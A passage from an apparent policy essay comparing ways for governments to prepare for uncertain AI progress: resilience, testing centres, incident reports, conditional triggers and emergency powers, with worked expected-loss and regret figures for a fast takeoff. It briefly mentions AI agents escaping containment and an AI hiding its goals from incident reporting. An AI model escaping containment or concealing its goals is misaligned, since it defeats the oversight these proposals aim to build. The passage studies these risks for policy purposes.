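The probability of a catastrophe here is the evidence for it divided by all the evidence, for and against. On these figures, the two groups would disagree only about the strength of the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. A minister could respond by funding research, which would make less sense if the groups had drawn opposite conclusions from the same strong evidence. Lohn therefore suggests asking every expert to rate the strength of the evidence that the risk will occur and, separately, of the evidence that it won't.

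The method has a problem when an analyst combines experts' answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 32 per cent and the Plausibility is 100 per cent. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives about 4 per cent for both figures, while another gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming, and accepts that his figures, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

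Belief and Plausibility describe what experts know better than a single number does, but a minister can't choose a policy from them alone. Even if she refuses to name a probability, choosing resilience alone to minimise expected loss means acting as if the chance of a takeoff were below 8 per cent, given the losses in the first table. A rough range may be enough. If she thinks the chance is between 10 and 45 per cent, she can choose the trigger policy without narrowing the range further. If her range runs from 1 to 95 per cent, expected loss can't settle the choice, and she has to rely on regret or her own judgement.

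### Preparing to regulate

The fullest case for keeping options open comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

- AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did might arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
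- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might reject the first assumption and still want most of the measures. Winter and Bullock want companies to publish some safety information and send more sensitive details to a federal office. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

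They would also let regulators update legal definitions. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

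Winter and Bullock's first priority is hiring. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they think even Britain spends far too little. They want more experts in government than current rules require, in case a model suddenly threatens national security "as contemplated in AI 2027". They also suggest a reserve corps of industry specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency.

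The word "radical" refers mainly to the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify a measure even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Such reasoning can justify nearly any expense, and if AI stays normal, the same money might have done more good in hospital cybersecurity. Most of the measures are cheap, though, so an official can adopt them without accepting the argument for almost unlimited spending.

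### Resilience as a hedge

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, Jackson (2026) discusses AI accidents that are too small to count as catastrophes. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents because they act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that were already fragile.

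Supporters of resilience usually present it as a safety measure. Jackson thinks it could also help a country win the economic competition over AI, because damage from AI reduces the country's net benefit. In his example, a runner-up that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5 per cent less damage from it eventually overtakes the leader.

How soon the runner-up catches up with the leader depends on how much damage AI does. Suppose the runner-up starts two years late but avoids the damage. If AI brings each country benefits worth 200 a year and does 100 a year in damage to the leader, the runner-up draws level four years after the leader started. If the benefits are worth 105 and the damage is 5, it takes 42 years. Jackson's argument about competition is therefore much stronger when accidents consume a large share of the gains.

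Many of his measures are simple. A company could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn an order for one spare part into an order for thousands. A power company could keep a way to run its network manually. Data centres could develop ways to cut off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's, and cities could check whether their emergency managers have the legal power to order such a cutoff. People could keep some savings in an account that their AI agent can't reach.

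Most of these defences work even if no one knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI caused the trouble. This makes them unusually robust, because the two accounts disagree most about who the dangerous actor would be. Some would also help if AI caused no trouble. Better protection against disease, for example, would help in a natural epidemic.

But Jackson sets aside the most extreme futures, and he stresses that his paper is not an argument against prevention. He makes a good case for adding resilience to another policy, but not for relying on it alone. In the invented example, resilience alone leads to a loss of 100 in a takeoff. Better defences would have to cut that loss to 40 just to match the trigger policy's largest regret.

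### Testing, incident reports and conditional rules

A government testing centre is useful whichever account is right. If AI stays normal, its staff can test whether a new model helps criminals break into banks. If a takeoff begins, they can measure how much of a company's research is automated. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI, the US centre, a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate.

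Egan, Michaels and Withers go further in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security. They want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case companies stop cooperating voluntarily. They also propose quarterly reports to Congress on AI and national security, with more detailed ones if particular problems arise.

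Incident reports would give these officials evidence from real failures. LawAI (2026), which held an event on the subject on 24 August 2026, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute as organisations that had recently disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. The inclusion of a government institute suggests that testing dangerous systems is itself risky. However, incident reports would reveal little about an AI that hid its goals.

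Egan and colleagues want the government to define an "AI incident" before a crisis. Their definition would separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI, and both from failures that spread to critical infrastructure. If agencies counted different things, officials could mistake a change in reporting habits for a change in AI.

A conditional rule turns such evidence into action. It needs a measurement, a threshold, someone to check the figures and a consequence that lawmakers have already approved. For example, a law might require a company to pause its largest training runs if independent auditors found that AI had tripled the speed of the company's research.

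The consequence has to be ready in advance because ordinary rule-making is slow. According to Egan and colleagues, a federal rule typically takes two to three years. In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, so a rule that officials started writing only after the trigger was met would come too late. If companies reported every three months and auditors needed two more months to check the figures, officials might have only four of the nine months left to enforce a limit.

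Egan and colleagues therefore recommend *policy playbooks*, which set out the powers available for each kind of emergency and who has to approve them. Such plans go out of date unless someone maintains them. The US government's plan for responding to cyberattacks went eight years without a substantial revision. A playbook for AI could go out of date sooner, because the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled over 180 days in 2025.

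A government could also limit the pace of AI development continuously instead of waiting for a single threshold. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator and a firm that takes more risk than society would like. People in the model learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In the model, a speed limit that changes with the evidence works well whatever the firm wants and however it learns. It is also the only robust rule that the regulator would not later want to abandon. A real regulator would still have to measure AI's progress well enough to enforce the limit, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests this would be hard.

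### Emergency powers in normal times

Powers created for a takeoff might be used when there isn't one. Egan and colleagues note that an American president can already activate more than 130 laws by declaring a national emergency. Presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the main statute since 1976, and in 65 of them they relied on a law that lets them regulate international transactions.

Winter and Bullock take the danger seriously. They cite the government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract. They therefore left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They argue that hiring experts, testing models and protecting whistleblowers give officials few ways to punish anyone, and that elected politicians can supervise the rest. They also suggest that governments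 use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

Bullock (2026), in a shorter article for AI Frontiers, adds that companies may come to value a capable regulator, because a government with no expertise might impose much cruder rules if the public suddenly demanded action on AI. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss at will. That makes it harder to build a stable body of experts, and White House supervision is no safeguard if the White House itself abuses the power.

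These replies support the preparations better than the triggers. A trigger is useful only if it activates a real power to stop a company, and someone could misuse that power. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring independent auditors to confirm the measurement, letting courts review the decision, and making the limits expire unless Congress renews them. But each safeguard that applies before the limits take effect uses up some of the few months a government might have to act.

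### Triggers that come too late

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. According to FAS, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption counts against their plan here. If institutions take years to build and a takeoff is only a year away, a government that starts now will not have them ready in time. An official who trusts the AI 2027 team's forecasts of late 2026 and doubts that triggers could be ready has good reason to prefer strict limits immediately. With the late-trigger loss of 70, strict limits have the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is above about 0.29.

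Even unreliable triggers can be worth having, however. If *p* is 0.3 and the triggers would fire late in four takeoffs out of five, the trigger policy's expected loss is 26.2, slightly below the 27 for strict limits. Minimax regret favors strict limits, because it counts a late trigger in full however unlikely it is. Officials who choose between these methods are deciding how much weight to give the worst case.

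A government could also set the threshold lower and accept more false alarms. Suppose this reduced the loss in a takeoff to 30 but raised the loss in a normal world to 20. The largest regret would fall from 20 to 15. However, for any value of *p*, either the original trigger policy or strict limits would have an expected loss at least as low. A government that trusted its estimate of *p* would therefore have no reason to choose the more sensitive trigger, but one that did not might choose it to limit its largest regret.

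Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that people should accept deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world and plan a portfolio of work that covers a range of dates instead of just one. A government might have one team prepare measures it could use within six months, even if they were crude, while another spent five years building a proper regulator. The crude measures would probably be worse, but they would be ready if the takeoff came early.

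### Too weak for either world

The measures that both sides endorsed in 2025, including audits and whistleblower laws, may seem inadequate to people on either side. Those who expect a takeoff may complain that these measures can reveal a dangerous project but not stop it, while those who expect AI to stay normal may point out that the same measures do nothing for a translator who has lost her job.

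Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway while continuing to argue for more. They see no realistic chance that the United States or Europe will soon agree to a treaty against advanced AI or halt the construction of data centres. Bullock thinks their approach beats the status quo under most views of AI. Their reply is persuasive if a modest law gives officials evidence and experience that make a stronger one easier to pass later, but less so if politicians pass the modest law, announce that they have dealt with AI and turn to other issues. The reply also does little for the translator, who needs a separate policy on jobs.

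The complaint about weakness also concerns how bad a takeoff would be. Suppose every loss in the takeoff column of the first table were ten times as large, because the outcome might be extinction. The largest regret would be 200 for the trigger policy and still 25 for strict limits. The trigger policy would have the lowest expected loss over a smaller range of *p*, from about 1 to 9 per cent. Ministers who used the same method and probabilities but different estimates of these losses would therefore disagree about whether the policy is robust or reckless.

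Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits of AI might be just as large as the dangers. Powerful AI in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so strict limits might also lead to enormous numbers of deaths. With the tenfold losses, the loss from strict limits in a normal world would have to exceed 205, instead of 30, before the trigger policy again had the smallest maximum regret.
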